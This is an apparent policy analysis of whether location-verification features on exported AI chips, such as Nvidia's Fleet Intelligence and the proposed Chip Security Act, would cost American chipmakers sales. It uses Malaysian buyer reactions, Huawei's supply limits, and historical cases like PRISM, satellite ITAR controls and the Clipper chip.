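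Nvidia's own figures cover sales lost to a US licensing requirement, not to chip governance features. *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusation of Hidden Controls*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that the company mentioned billions of dollars in reduced revenue guidance from paused H20 sales and warned that mandatory controls could do further harm. The announcement of the Fleet Intelligence requirement included neither the added cost nor the revenue at stake.

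According to Semafor, US officials were drafting conditions in January 2026 for selling H200s to China, including a rule that sellers must know who a buyer's cloud customers were before shipping. Teter reportedly called this rule a deal-killer. Nvidia also asked to raise the threshold for vetting buyers from a few thousand chips to tens of thousands. Teter's claim was about identifying users rather than locating chips, and Teter made it in a negotiation, where exaggeration is normal. But it suggests that Nvidia may worry more about rules that reveal its customers' customers than about location checks.

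Nvidia may not have given a figure because it doesn't know how customers would react, or because a forecast could mislead investors or help its competitors. But an unquantified warning is also more convenient for a lobbyist, because nobody can check it. Nvidia has put numbers on other uncertain sales, such as the $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s it said it might ship in one quarter of 2025. It will soon be better able to estimate how location checks affect sales, since it will know which neoclouds accept Fleet Intelligence, which ask for a concession and which stop ordering.

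## What buyers outside China say and do

Buyers outside China have so far given little sign that they would refuse American AI chips over location verification. Malaysia has come closest to choosing Chinese chips for a government project, but the reported motive was control of its data rather than fear of trackers. Most dissatisfied buyers would struggle to find a replacement, because Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's and Huawei can't make enough of them. Distrust could cost American companies more sales if Chinese chips become faster and easier to get.

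### Predictions that allies would switch

Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council predicted in DQ India that the Chip Security Act would push US allies towards Chinese suppliers. CSIS warns that buyers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may look for suppliers they consider more neutral. Neither cites a survey of chip buyers in Europe, the Gulf, India or Southeast Asia, or a public tender that excluded chips with a location function.

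Flynn's evidence is mostly about software. He also says traditional allies are telling technology companies that US vendors "need not apply" for contracts, but he doesn't say whether any of those contracts were for chips.

Buyers who distrust American software and cloud services won't necessarily buy fewer American chips. A cloud company holds its customers' data and can stop serving them at any time, while a chip in the customer's own building keeps working without the seller's help. Fear of being cut off is therefore a much stronger objection to a kill switch or an operating licence, which could stop the chip from working, than to a location check. That fear may even increase chip sales, because a government that leaves an American cloud needs its own data centre and may well fill it with Nvidia chips. Anyone estimating chip sales from a survey about dependence on US cloud services would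 miss this possible gain and might predict a loss instead.

In a closer comparison from defence, CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because its embedded software could give the United States some control over it. This is evidence that European governments take remote control of hardware seriously when they decide what to buy, though CSIS also cites rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy. The comparison is also imperfect because fighters stay in service for decades and governments can buy capable ones from European manufacturers, while AI chips age within a few years and have few close substitutes.

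Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that US allies and middle powers should be careful about relying on AI technology they don't control. The main reason it gives is that American policy is unpredictable. President Trump scrapped his predecessor's limits on chip exports in May 2025 and later relaxed controls on the H200, while Congress was trying to tighten the rules. A buyer who wants to diversify for this reason might do so whether or not chips had a location check. A stable, narrowly written location requirement could even reassure such a buyer if it replaced rules that changed every year.

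### Malaysia's sovereign AI cloud

Malaysia's government plans to spend 2 billion ringgit (about $490 million) on a national AI cloud. By September 2026 it was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. Choosing them would make Malaysia the first foreign government known to have officially picked Chinese AI accelerators over American ones. Huawei was also competing to build an AI data centre for Egypt's government, and US officials were preparing a counterbid.

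Losing a project like Malaysia's would cost the seller more than $120 million if half the budget went on accelerators and the seller kept half of that as profit. That is about ten times the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of what the government would spend to administer the Chip Security Act. The figure is only an illustration, because people familiar with the plan did not know how many chips Malaysia would buy.

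However, little of that loss would count as a cost of chip governance features. The government said it aimed to keep classified information and personal data out of reach of foreign laws, and one person familiar with its thinking said it regarded the choice of chips as purely commercial. When Malaysia was considering Huawei, Nvidia's location software was still optional and the Chip Security Act was not law. Malaysian officials may have worried about future tracking rules, but the reporting contains no mention of this.

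The United States responded with funding for the project. Malaysia announced on 18 November that the contribution would be $50 million and that American companies might take part, according to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*. That is about a tenth of the planned budget. The contribution is somewhat like the discount a distrustful customer might demand, except that American taxpayers would pay for it instead of the chipmaker. An estimate based only on company accounts would miss this kind of spending.

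Malaysia did not promise to buy American chips in return. It kept control of design and procurement, and said the infrastructure and its data would remain in its "possession, custody and control". A ping that shows Nvidia which country a chip is in is probably compatible with that condition, at least if Malaysia agrees to the ping. An operating licence that a foreign company or government could decline to renew would be much harder to reconcile with the condition.

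### A government that wants more information about chips

Malaysia's wider policy suggests that buyers' governments do not object to chip tracking in principle. In June 2025, its trade ministry said that local data centres could decide for themselves whom to lease computing power to, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026). In July 2026, the ministry introduced requirements for the export and transshipment of powerful American AI chips. When the US government imposed its new licensing rule in November, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data-centre operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

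Johari also plans to legally require data centres to report how many chips they import. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the requirement would cover only chips under US export controls. On 1 December, he told Parliament that he had asked Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

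Malaysian buyers may still not welcome a location check run from the United States. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and much of it depends on American chips, so the government had little choice but to cooperate. The government also wants the information for its own registry, and may feel differently about an American company or agency holding it.

Data-centre operators have a more specific concern about confidentiality. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, according to an article from Malaysia's The Star republished by The Straits Times. Companies that only provide the building and power may not know who uses the chips. Tan wants a secure reporting system that identifies the affected sites without exposing commercial secrets. These objections are mainly about naming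 users, which ping-based verification doesn't require.

### First reactions to Nvidia's requirement

Nvidia's requirement that non-US neoclouds use its location software, announced on 30 November 2026, should eventually provide better evidence. A few days after the announcement, it was too early for the requirement to have affected orders, and the coverage included almost no comment from the companies it applies to.

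The most direct reaction came from Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a regional hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that the new US export rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed background checks, and that they risked "vilifying an entire region". He was more positive about the location software. If promising to install it would help his customers get approval for chips, he said, "by all means, we're going to do it".

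Rudometkin sells chips, so he has more reason to accept the location software than a customer who must run it. But his answer shows that a customer who would object to the software on its own may accept it in return for a faster licence. If the US government doesn't offer that benefit, Rudometkin's reaction is weaker evidence that customers will cooperate.

Share prices suggest that investors weren't alarmed. Moran (2026) reported in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs* that shares in two companies the requirement could affect, Australia's IREN and the Dutch-based Nebius, rose about 9% after the announcement. However, other news may have moved the shares, and investors may have expected the requirement to hurt smaller rivals more. Share prices also don't show whether the neoclouds' own customers, such as European companies with sensitive data, will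 object later.

TecnoAndroid notes that European cloud providers don't yet know how the requirement will affect the monitoring data they send to Nvidia, the records they must keep for audits or the checks they must make on clients. Nvidia's announcement did not address the effect on their contracts. A cloud provider that has promised a client not to share operating data might have to renegotiate. The time and concessions this takes would be part of the trust cost if Nvidia ended up paying for them.

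Sales in Southeast Asia will be a poor test of the location-check requirement. Nvidia had already told the server makers Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia because of the US licensing rule, according to The Rakyat Post. Operators had 90 days to get a licence but no instructions on how to apply. Shares in YTL Power, a Malaysian company with data-centre interests, fell 10.4% on 26 November, while the main Malaysian index rose. Investors evidently cared a lot about losing access to chips, so it is plausible that many operators would accept a location check to get them back.

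Orders from neoclouds in countries such as the Netherlands and Australia would be more informative, because the requirement applies there but the new country-based licensing rule doesn't. The comparison would still be imperfect, because Nvidia is introducing the remote-access rules worldwide at the same time.

### Whether buyers have anywhere else to go

A buyer who rejects Nvidia's requirement could buy from another American company, such as AMD. Nvidia would lose the sale, but the US chip industry would not. Switching to AMD would be less useful under the Chip Security Act, which would cover AMD's advanced data-centre chips too. A location function that only one company requires could therefore cost that company more sales than a law that also applies to its American competitors, even if buyers dislike the law more.

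Some customers may spread their orders for unrelated reasons. An analyst at RHB Investment Bank said cloud providers might use several chip suppliers for future expansions in Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). Nvidia was between chief executives at the time, and his larger worry was whether it could keep progressing technically under new leadership. He still expected chip orders for data centres already under construction to remain largely intact for six to 12 months.

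CSIS suggests that chipmakers in Europe and Israel could benefit by presenting themselves as neutral, but it doesn't name a product that could replace Nvidia's. Huawei is the more realistic foreign alternative, but its chips are far behind Nvidia's. The following figures come from the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, and the later Huawei figures are the company's plans. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second, and FP8 is a low-precision number format common in AI work.

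| Chip | Target date | FP8 petaflops | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia R200 | Late 2026 | 17.5 | 19.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 9.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 38.4 |

A buyer would need 17 or 18 of Huawei's late-2026 chips to match the raw FP8 performance of one of Nvidia's. Huawei compensates by linking very large numbers of chips, but this uses a lot of electricity. The gap with older Nvidia chips is smaller. Tom's Hardware gives the 2023 H200 twice the performance of the Ascend 960DT, but its H200 figure appears to assume a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. Without the shortcut, the two chips would perform roughly the same.

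**Software** also makes it hard to switch from Nvidia, because developers have written much of the world's AI software for its chips and moving it takes time and skilled staff. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that leading Chinese AI developers such as DeepSeek still rely largely on Nvidia chips to train their models, although they use more Chinese chips to run the finished models. If these companies find it hard to train models without Nvidia despite strong political reasons to use Huawei, a European or Indian company with similar needs probably would too.

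Supply may be the tightest limit on Huawei's sales abroad. In June 2026 the company was considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Three months later its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said it couldn't meet demand even in China and had no plan for a full international expansion. DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at one site, equal to more than a quarter of all the accelerators Huawei shipped in the first half of the year. Huawei also raised the 950DT's price by 60%, which a company trying to win foreign customers would normally avoid.

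American pressure adds to the risk of switching to Huawei. US officials warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend 910C anywhere could violate US export rules, so a company that switched might risk losing access to other American technology. That risk reduces the sales Nvidia would lose to Huawei, though it may also add to the resentment that makes buyers want an alternative.

These limits also make Flynn's prediction about "tracking-free" marketing hard to test for now, because a company that can't fill its existing orders has little reason to advertise for more. Flynn gives no example of a company already advertising its chips that way, and Huawei's pitch in September was about computing power, chip design and large clusters.

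### Why better substitutes would make distrust more expensive

When the alternatives are poor, fewer customers stop buying a chip than say they distrust it. Suppose a customer can do a job with one Nvidia chip for $25,000, while rival chips would cost $40,000 for the same job, including the extra hardware, electricity and software changes. The customer would pay up to $2,000 to avoid the Nvidia chip's location function. It would truthfully say in a survey that it distrusts the chip, but it would still buy it because switching would cost $15,000 more.

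Now suppose the rival improves until the same work costs $26,500. Switching costs only $1,500 more, so a customer who would pay $2,000 to avoid the location function leaves. The customer's distrust hasn't changed, but the seller now loses its whole profit on the chip, which is $12,500 if profit is half the price. The seller could keep the customer with a discount of a little over $500, so distrust costs it at least that much in this example. If many customers are in a similar position, a modest improvement by a rival could lead many of them to switch or demand discounts at about the same time.

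Nvidia will also improve its chips, so Huawei's progress won't necessarily close the gap. Huawei's planned 2029 chip would have less than half the FP8 performance of the chip Nvidia scheduled for 2026. Customers who train the largest models are therefore unlikely to move to Huawei in large numbers for several years.

Government buyers may switch much sooner. They have the strongest reasons to worry about foreign control and often need less computing power than an AI company. Malaysia, for example, was considering the Ascend 910C, which is older than any Huawei chip in the table. Huawei's capacity shortage wouldn't necessarily prevent such a sale, since Xu said the company still supplies limited volumes to countries with particularly strong demand. If Malaysia spent half its budget on chips at $25,000 each, it would buy about 10,000, less than 2% of what Huawei shipped in six months.

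## Earlier cases of sales lost to controls or distrust

In 2013, after leaks about US government surveillance, a Washington think tank predicted that American cloud companies would lose up to $35 billion of foreign revenue within three years. By 2015 those companies had increased their share of the Western European market by a third. US satellite makers fared much worse after the government tightened their export licensing in 1999. Their share of world revenue fell from 63% to 41%, and companies were still reporting lost sales more than a decade later. The most likely reason is that satellite buyers could find good alternatives in Europe, while most cloud customers could not.

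These two cases, along with American encryption products in the 1990s and Cisco's routers, give a range of past losses that a study of AI chips could use. But none of them involved a feature like ping-based verification, and they can't show how likely a backlash against such a feature would be.

### The Clipper chip and encryption exports

The Clipper chip, an encryption device that critics often compare with location verification, failed commercially. The National Security Agency (NSA) developed it in 1993, and in 1994 a researcher at AT&T revealed a major flaw in the function that gave officials access. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, and the Clinton administration and Congress lost interest in it.

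This case is poor evidence of how many sales a governance feature costs. The chip was new, so there were no earlier sales to compare, and nobody knows how well it would have sold without government access. The flaw came to light within about a year, which makes it hard to separate distrust of the government from ordinary doubts about a faulty product. Phone makers could also leave the chip out and keep their customers, while makers of advanced AI chips couldn't leave out a location function if the Commerce Department required one for exports.

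US export controls restricted foreign sales of strong encryption products that companies were already selling, which gave foreign customers a reason to buy from someone else. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* put American encryption manufacturers' possible lost sales at as much as $60 billion by the end of the 1990s. The Clinton administration had responded to the demand for encryption by proposing key escrow, in which users would deposit their decoding keys with the FBI or an approved third party.

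The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, studied these policies for Congress for two years and published its findings in 1996. It found that the controls were damaging the American information technology industry and recommended relaxing them as quickly as possible, according to Tech Monitor. The study's committee expected foreign competitors to meet the demand that American companies could not. It also opposed immediate, aggressive promotion of key escrow, although it thought some pilot projects worthwhile, Tech Monitor reported.

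The committee's view is good evidence that the controls did some harm, but it doesn't confirm the $60 billion figure. That figure was an upper limit, and there doesn't seem to be a reliable measurement of actual losses. Encryption is often one function of a larger product, so estimates can vary widely depending on whether they count only the encryption software or the whole computer system that a customer bought elsewhere. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000, around the end of the forecast period, but without a measured loss it is impossible to say how long the industry took to recover.

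Encryption controls also differ from location checks because they made the exported product worse. Foreign customers who bought weakened American encryption software got less protection, whether or not they trusted the US government. The closest equivalent for AI chips would be a limit on how fast exported chips can exchange data.

### The cloud forecasts of 2013

In June 2013 the press published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. They described PRISM, a programme for obtaining data from American internet companies. Foreign customers could still use American cloud services, so any sales lost because they no longer wanted to would be a trust cost.

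The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, published a forecast two months later. Castro (2013), in *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*, estimated that American providers would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion of revenue from 2014 to 2016. For each year, the calculation was:

annual loss = cloud spending outside the US × (US share without PRISM − US share with PRISM)

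Castro expected customers outside the United States to spend $113.9 billion on cloud computing in 2016. He thought American companies would have 75% of that market without the leaks. He estimated that the leaks would reduce their share by 10 to 20 percentage points, a loss of $11.4 billion to $22.8 billion that year. That is 13% to 27% of the foreign revenue he thought they would otherwise have earned.

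The drop of 10 to 20 percentage points came from a survey of members of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in June and July 2013. Among respondents outside the United States, 10% said they had cancelled a project with an American cloud provider and 56% said they would be less likely to use one. Castro admitted that the data was thin. These answers don't measure what share of spending American companies would lose, because a customer that cancels one project may keep the rest of its business with the same company, and one that says it is "less likely" to buy may still do so.

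The high estimate also depends heavily on the final year. The loss in 2014 is $3.8 billion in both estimates, but nearly two-thirds of the high estimate's $35 billion would come in 2016. Castro was using a survey taken within weeks of the leaks to predict that distrust would grow for three years.

Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* went higher, suggesting that the loss could reach $180 billion, but called this "probably unrealistic". Forrester added $10 billion for American customers who would avoid American providers in their overseas business. It also assumed that other governments' surveillance would cost non-US providers $100 billion, including losses in hosting and outsourcing. With Castro's $35 billion, these items add up to only $145 billion. Forrester seems to have reached $180 billion by counting a separate $35 billion, for non-US cloud providers, twice.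 In any case, most of the forecast loss would have fallen on non-US providers.

In June 2015, ITIF (2015) said the total cost "will likely far exceed" its original estimate of $35 billion because the damage had spread beyond cloud computing. Castro told Fortune (2015) that ITIF could not cap the figure because it saw no end to the losses. The open-ended losses made the total uncertain, but they were not evidence that it was large.

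### What happened to American cloud companies

American providers grew quickly in Europe after the leaks. The research firm IDC found that their combined revenue from cloud infrastructure in Western Europe increased two and a half times, to more than $2 billion, according to CIO. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and IBM increased their share of that market by a third, to 40% in 2015.

IDC covered cloud infrastructure in one region, while Castro forecast the whole market outside the United States, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how wrong his forecast was. But he expected the American share to fall from 85% in 2014 to 75% in 2016 even without PRISM. The American share rose in the region IDC covered, even though the German interior minister had advised people who feared interception to avoid American servers and another German politician had called for a boycott.

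European companies did not catch up later either. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) found that their share of the European market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and then stayed about the same. Their revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold. Synergy attributes this to the scale of American companies' investment in European facilities, about €10 billion every quarter, which no European rival could match.

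Distrust can cost companies sales even while their market share grows. Carsten Casper, an analyst at Gartner, told CIO that cloud computing would have grown faster in Europe without the leaks and the earlier concerns about American surveillance law. If American companies would otherwise have reached 45% of the market, they lost sales even though their share rose to 40%. Nobody can observe that missing growth directly, so it is easier to use the outcome to disprove a forecast of falling sales than to measure what distrust cost.

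Surveys that asked about motives produced much smaller numbers than those that asked about intentions. SmartData Collective's *Forrester Releases Report on Impact of Snowden Revelations* describes a survey of 1,668 people who make technology decisions for companies outside the United States. About 26% said their company had halted or reduced spending with American internet-based services because of security concerns. Only 34% of that group, or about 9% of all respondents, said the main reason was fear of spying by intelligence agencies. Attributing the whole 26% to surveillance would have made the problem look almost three times as large.

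Some of the distrust also came before the leaks. Capacity Media reported that 48% of respondents to a November 2012 survey by the security company Lieberman Software said fear of government snooping discouraged them from using the cloud. That concern shouldn't be attributed to the leaks.

Many customers kept their American provider and protected themselves in other ways. Forrester's *PRISM’s Business Impact* reported that less than a third of non-US companies had moved data away from American partners, while more than 90% said the leak had increased their use of encryption. Forrester now forecast a loss of $47 billion over three years, based on how much companies said they were pulling back. This is higher than Castro's figure, but it covers outsourcing as well as cloud services.

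Providers had to spend money to keep these customers. Amazon won the energy company Enel as a customer by promising to keep its data in Germany. Microsoft had Deutsche Telekom operate one of its German data centres, an arrangement that Casper called the most extreme of its kind. The extra expense of such arrangements is a cost of distrust that market share figures don't include. Meanwhile, smaller American companies that sold encryption gained customers. Dawn reported that Silent Circle, which encrypted phone calls and texts, said its revenue quadrupled from a small base between May and June 2013. These gains offset a little of the industry's loss.

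The American share did not visibly fall, so there was no recovery to measure. Within about two years, the published figures already indicated the opposite of what had been forecast.

### Satellites after 1999

The satellite case has the best data because the US government surveyed the industry. In 1998, Congress reclassified all satellites and their parts as weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market*. The change took effect in 1999 and moved licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department. American companies could still sell satellites abroad, but their customers faced longer waits and more uncertainty.

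The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) summarises a government study published in 2007. That study found that American companies' share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. It also estimated that the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cost the industry an average of $588 million a year in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006.

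BIS updated the evidence with a mandatory survey in 2012 and 2013. It received 3,780 completed responses, including 995 from organisations that used the export control system for space products or services. Of these 995, 35% said they had lost sales opportunities between 2009 and 2012. BIS asked each one to choose a dollar range, then added up the lower and upper ends separately to get a total of $988 million to $2 billion over the four years.

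The annual loss would therefore be $247 million to $500 million, somewhat less than in the earlier period. The damage may have been easing, but the second survey covered both export control systems and may have reached different companies. Its upper total is also uncertain, because two organisations each reported losing more than $100 million. If that was the highest range on the form, they could have lost far more.

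Most of the organisations that reported losses had lost less than $2 million, while the two largest losses came to at least $200 million, a fifth of the low estimate for the whole industry. An average across companies would therefore be misleading, and even more so for AI chips, where one company makes most of the sales.

Respondents said some foreign customers were surprised to learn that a licence could add six months to a contract. Others redesigned their products to avoid American parts or paid more to buy from a supplier elsewhere. Foreign companies advertised "ITAR-free" products, a phrase that respondents used 71 times. One American company said European suppliers had developed equivalents of its products at their customers' request and then sold them in the United States, so restricting exports also led to more competition at home.

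Sellers also turned away business. A total of 336 respondents said they had avoided exporting products or services subject to ITAR, often because they found the rules too complicated. One large company declined to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite manufacturer even though the customer said the magnets weren't controlled. Similarly, a small reseller might stop exporting AI chips because it fears a penalty for getting a location check wrong. A study that covers only foreign buyers' objections to AI chip rules would miss these lost sales.

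Companies that wanted looser rules had a reason to exaggerate their losses, because the government was considering loosening them at the time. The Aerospace Industries Association, which campaigned for reform, claimed that manufacturers had lost $21 billion in satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009, according to Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*. That is about $2 billion a year, more than three times the government's estimate for 2003–06. But the government's survey may also have missed some losses, because companies that had gone out of business couldn't respond, and small suppliers that left licensing to their customers may not have known why orders stopped.

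The fall in market share depends just as much on the dates and measures chosen. The Space Review gives the American share as 83% before 1999 and 50% afterwards. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reports a study that found the share fell by 30 percentage points in 2000 alone, to 45%, compared with an average of 75% over most of the previous decade. All three comparisons imply that American companies lost 35% to 40% of their earlier share, and the last suggests that much of the loss came within two years.

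Export licensing wasn't the only cause of the decline. Via Satellite (2011) reported that advances in technology and swings in demand for spacecraft make the effect of the rules difficult to isolate. An earlier article, Via Satellite (2008), also blamed American companies' decision to outsource work and move it abroad. The Space Review said the controls had played a significant part but did not explain the entire decline. The 35% to 40% figure is therefore an upper limit on the market share lost to the controls over those years.

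The clearest link between the rules and lost orders is in China. After the policy changed, Chinese operators bought European satellites and none that were subject to US export controls, according to The Space Review. But the US government might have refused to license some of those sales anyway, so distrust can't explain all of the lost orders.

The government began moving many commercial satellites back to Commerce Department licensing in 2014, 15 years after the stricter rules began. It is unclear how much of the market American companies have recovered since. The reform made exporting easier, but foreign rivals had already grown, and 128 respondents to the BIS survey said the controls had helped create competitors.

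### Cisco and hidden access to routers

No well-documented case shows what happens to sales when customers learn that a seller or government can remotely disable equipment they bought. The closest case with any sales data is that of Cisco, the American network equipment maker, which involved covert access rather than remote disabling. Reports based on the Snowden documents said the NSA was secretly inserting surveillance tools into routers, servers and other equipment. This hurt Cisco's foreign sales, according to ITIF's 2015 report as summarised by AIwire (2015).

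Cisco expected to lose roughly 10% of its revenue in one quarter because of the "Snowden effect", according to Business Insider's *New Report Shows Edward Snowden Is Seriously Damaging U.S. Tech Firms*, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. This is weaker evidence than the satellite data because it is a forecast that Business Insider reported second-hand, and because it covers all of Cisco's revenue and so doesn't show how many foreign customers left.

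China had other reasons to avoid Cisco. AIwire noted that Chinese internet carriers were removing Cisco's routers from their main networks before the leaks, during a dispute over whether the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE could sell network equipment in the United States. As in the Micron case a decade later, a Chinese customer's decision to stop buying American equipment could reflect retaliation or industrial policy as much as fear of surveillance. Cisco's 10% figure is best treated as the company's early estimate of the combined effect of these causes. There is no sound basis for estimating how long its sales took to recover.

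Cisco's case shows that a seller can lose sales because of something its government did without telling customers. Nvidia could promise never to install a kill switch and still face this kind of suspicion. But a hidden implant is much more alarming than a disclosed location function, so customers would probably react less strongly to an independently tested ping than they did to the implants in Cisco's equipment.

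### How AI chips differ

The cases resemble AI chips in some ways, but the resemblance depends on which feature and which buyer one has in mind.

| Case | Substitutes | What buyers could see | Who held control | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Phones without the chip | Government access was public, but the design had a hidden flaw | US government | No known shortage |
| Encryption exports | Foreign encryption products | The limits were public | US government, through licensing | Software is cheap to copy |
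| Cloud services | European providers, mostly much smaller | Surveillance was secret until the leaks | Providers held the data, and the government could obtain it | American providers were expanding |
| Satellites | Capable European satellites | Licence conditions were public | US government, through licensing | No known shortage |
| Cisco routers | Huawei, ZTE and others | Hidden implants | US government | No known shortage |
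| AI chips with a location check | AMD, or slower and scarce Huawei chips | The function can be public, though customers can't inspect everything | Nvidia for its own software; possibly the government under a new law | Short at times |

The availability of substitutes matters most. In this respect, companies that train large AI models are closer to the cloud customers of 2013, while a government with modest computing needs is closer to a satellite buyer in 2000. This could change over time, because the satellite controls encouraged European companies to develop products they had not offered before, and a location requirement that lasted 15 years would give Chinese chipmakers a similar opportunity.

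Disclosing a control can lose a company sales or help protect them. Satellite buyers knew about the licensing rules before they signed a contract, so they could easily avoid those rules. Cloud customers learned about PRISM all at once, when many already depended on American services. Nvidia has disclosed its location software, which gives worried buyers time to choose another supplier but also makes it less likely that customers will discover something worse later and leave at the same time.

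In most of these cases, the government controlled the feature or the licence. Nvidia runs its own location software, but that may not reassure customers if officials can obtain the data. Cloud customers in 2013 also had contracts with private companies, but still worried that the government could obtain their data.

The satellite case is also more about licensing delays than distrust of a product. It is a better guide to the effects of the licences that the Commerce Department began requiring in November 2026 for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries than to the effects of a location ping. Waiting was one of the things foreign satellite buyers disliked most, which suggests that location software could win sales if it helped customers get licences faster.

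A shortage of AI chips would also reduce the cost of losing a customer, because the seller could send the chips that a distrustful customer refused to another buyer and lose little or nothing. A satellite manufacturer that loses an order, by contrast, may have no other buyer for that satellite. Historical loss rates therefore need adjusting downwards for periods of shortage.

### A range of loss rates and delays

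The past cases suggest using a wide range for lost sales, from zero to about 40% of what a company sells to the affected buyers. At the low end, American cloud companies gained share in Western Europe after 2013, though they may have missed some growth. Cisco's expected 10% is also toward the low end, but it applied to the whole company. The satellite makers' 35% to 40% is the high end. It suits buyers who have good substitutes and also face long licensing delays, though even for them it includes losses with other causes.

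Castro's figures of 13% and 27% are within the range, but a study shouldn't use them as evidence because they were assumptions, and the loss they predicted didn't appear in later market figures. The finding that 9% of companies cut back because of spying is more useful, but it is a share of companies, not of sales. If those companies were typical in size and each cut its spending by a quarter, sellers would lose only about 2% of their revenue from the whole group.

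How quickly sales fell also varied. American satellite makers lost much of their market share within two years of the change, and companies were still reporting lost sales 10 to 13 years after it. In the cloud survey, some customers had cut spending within a year. AI chip buyers could also react in their next round of orders, but those with software written for Nvidia chips would need longer to switch. A study should therefore allow for an early loss among buyers who can switch easily and a later one if foreign suppliers improve. The later loss may continue after the government removes the rule that caused it, because the new foreign suppliers would still be in the market.

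These numbers can't show how likely an AI chip feature is to cause a backlash. Researchers and journalists chose these cases because something had gone wrong or seemed about to, and few people study products whose customers accept remote control without complaint. The cases leave out phones that owners can lock after a theft, which have sold very well, and chips whose makers can deactivate certain functions remotely.

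Counting only the features that caused controversy could greatly inflate an estimate of lost sales. Suppose companies introduce 10 governance features, two of which each reduce sales by 30% while the other eight have no effect. A researcher who finds only those two will report an average loss of 30%, although the average across all 10 is 6%. Nobody has compiled a full list of comparable features, so the share that reduced sales is unknown. Products that caused no controversy, such as phones, may also have been less intrusive, or sold to customers with less reason to worry about the US government. Adding them to the sample would therefore not be enough by itself to show how a foreign government would react to a tracked AI chip.

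## Which lost sales count as a cost

A lost sale is a cost of a chip governance feature only if the sale would have gone ahead without the feature and the seller can't find another buyer for the chip. Few lost sales would have met both conditions in December 2026, because Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed data-centre chips to China and customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could supply. Either situation could change, so a study of a law that would last for years shouldn't assume that lost sales will always cost so little.

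Whether a lost sale counts as a cost also depends on whose point of view you take. If smugglers can no longer get Nvidia's chips, Nvidia loses sales but the US government achieves its aim.

### Two baselines for China

A location check can't reduce sales of data-centre chips to China if the baseline contains none. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that Nvidia's forecast in November 2026 assumed no such sales.

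The other plausible baseline is the January 2026 policy of licensing H200s for Chinese customers. Under that policy, governance features could cost Nvidia sales, but not every lost sale counts as a cost of those features. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires applicants to list the chips' remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. If a Chinese cloud company won't reveal its customers, Nvidia loses the sale because of the licensing policy, not because of a location check.

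Beijing's import policy blocks many more sales. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible even though Washington had licensed more buyers. A month later, China was admitting some H200s case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), US licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000, a tenth of that maximum. A location check could put at risk only the chips that Beijing would otherwise have admitted.

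| Baseline | What happens without the feature | Sales in China that the feature could cost |
|---|---|---|
| No China sales | US rules, Beijing or Nvidia's own decision stops them | None |
| Licensed H200 sales, with Beijing rationing imports | Buyers receive a small part of their allowance | At most what Beijing would have admitted, such as the $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 |
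| Licensed H200 sales, with Beijing admitting them freely | Buyers receive most of what they order | Possibly several times as much, if Beijing treats the feature as a reason to refuse |

The Chip Security Act might not put all of these sales at risk, even under the licensed baselines. Huizenga's June 2026 text would cover H200s licensed for China, but the Commerce Secretary could treat them differently from chips sold elsewhere, since a check designed to show that a chip isn't in China is of little use when the chip is allowed to be there. If the Secretary required only an attestation for those chips, Beijing would have less to object to, although it might still object to the law.

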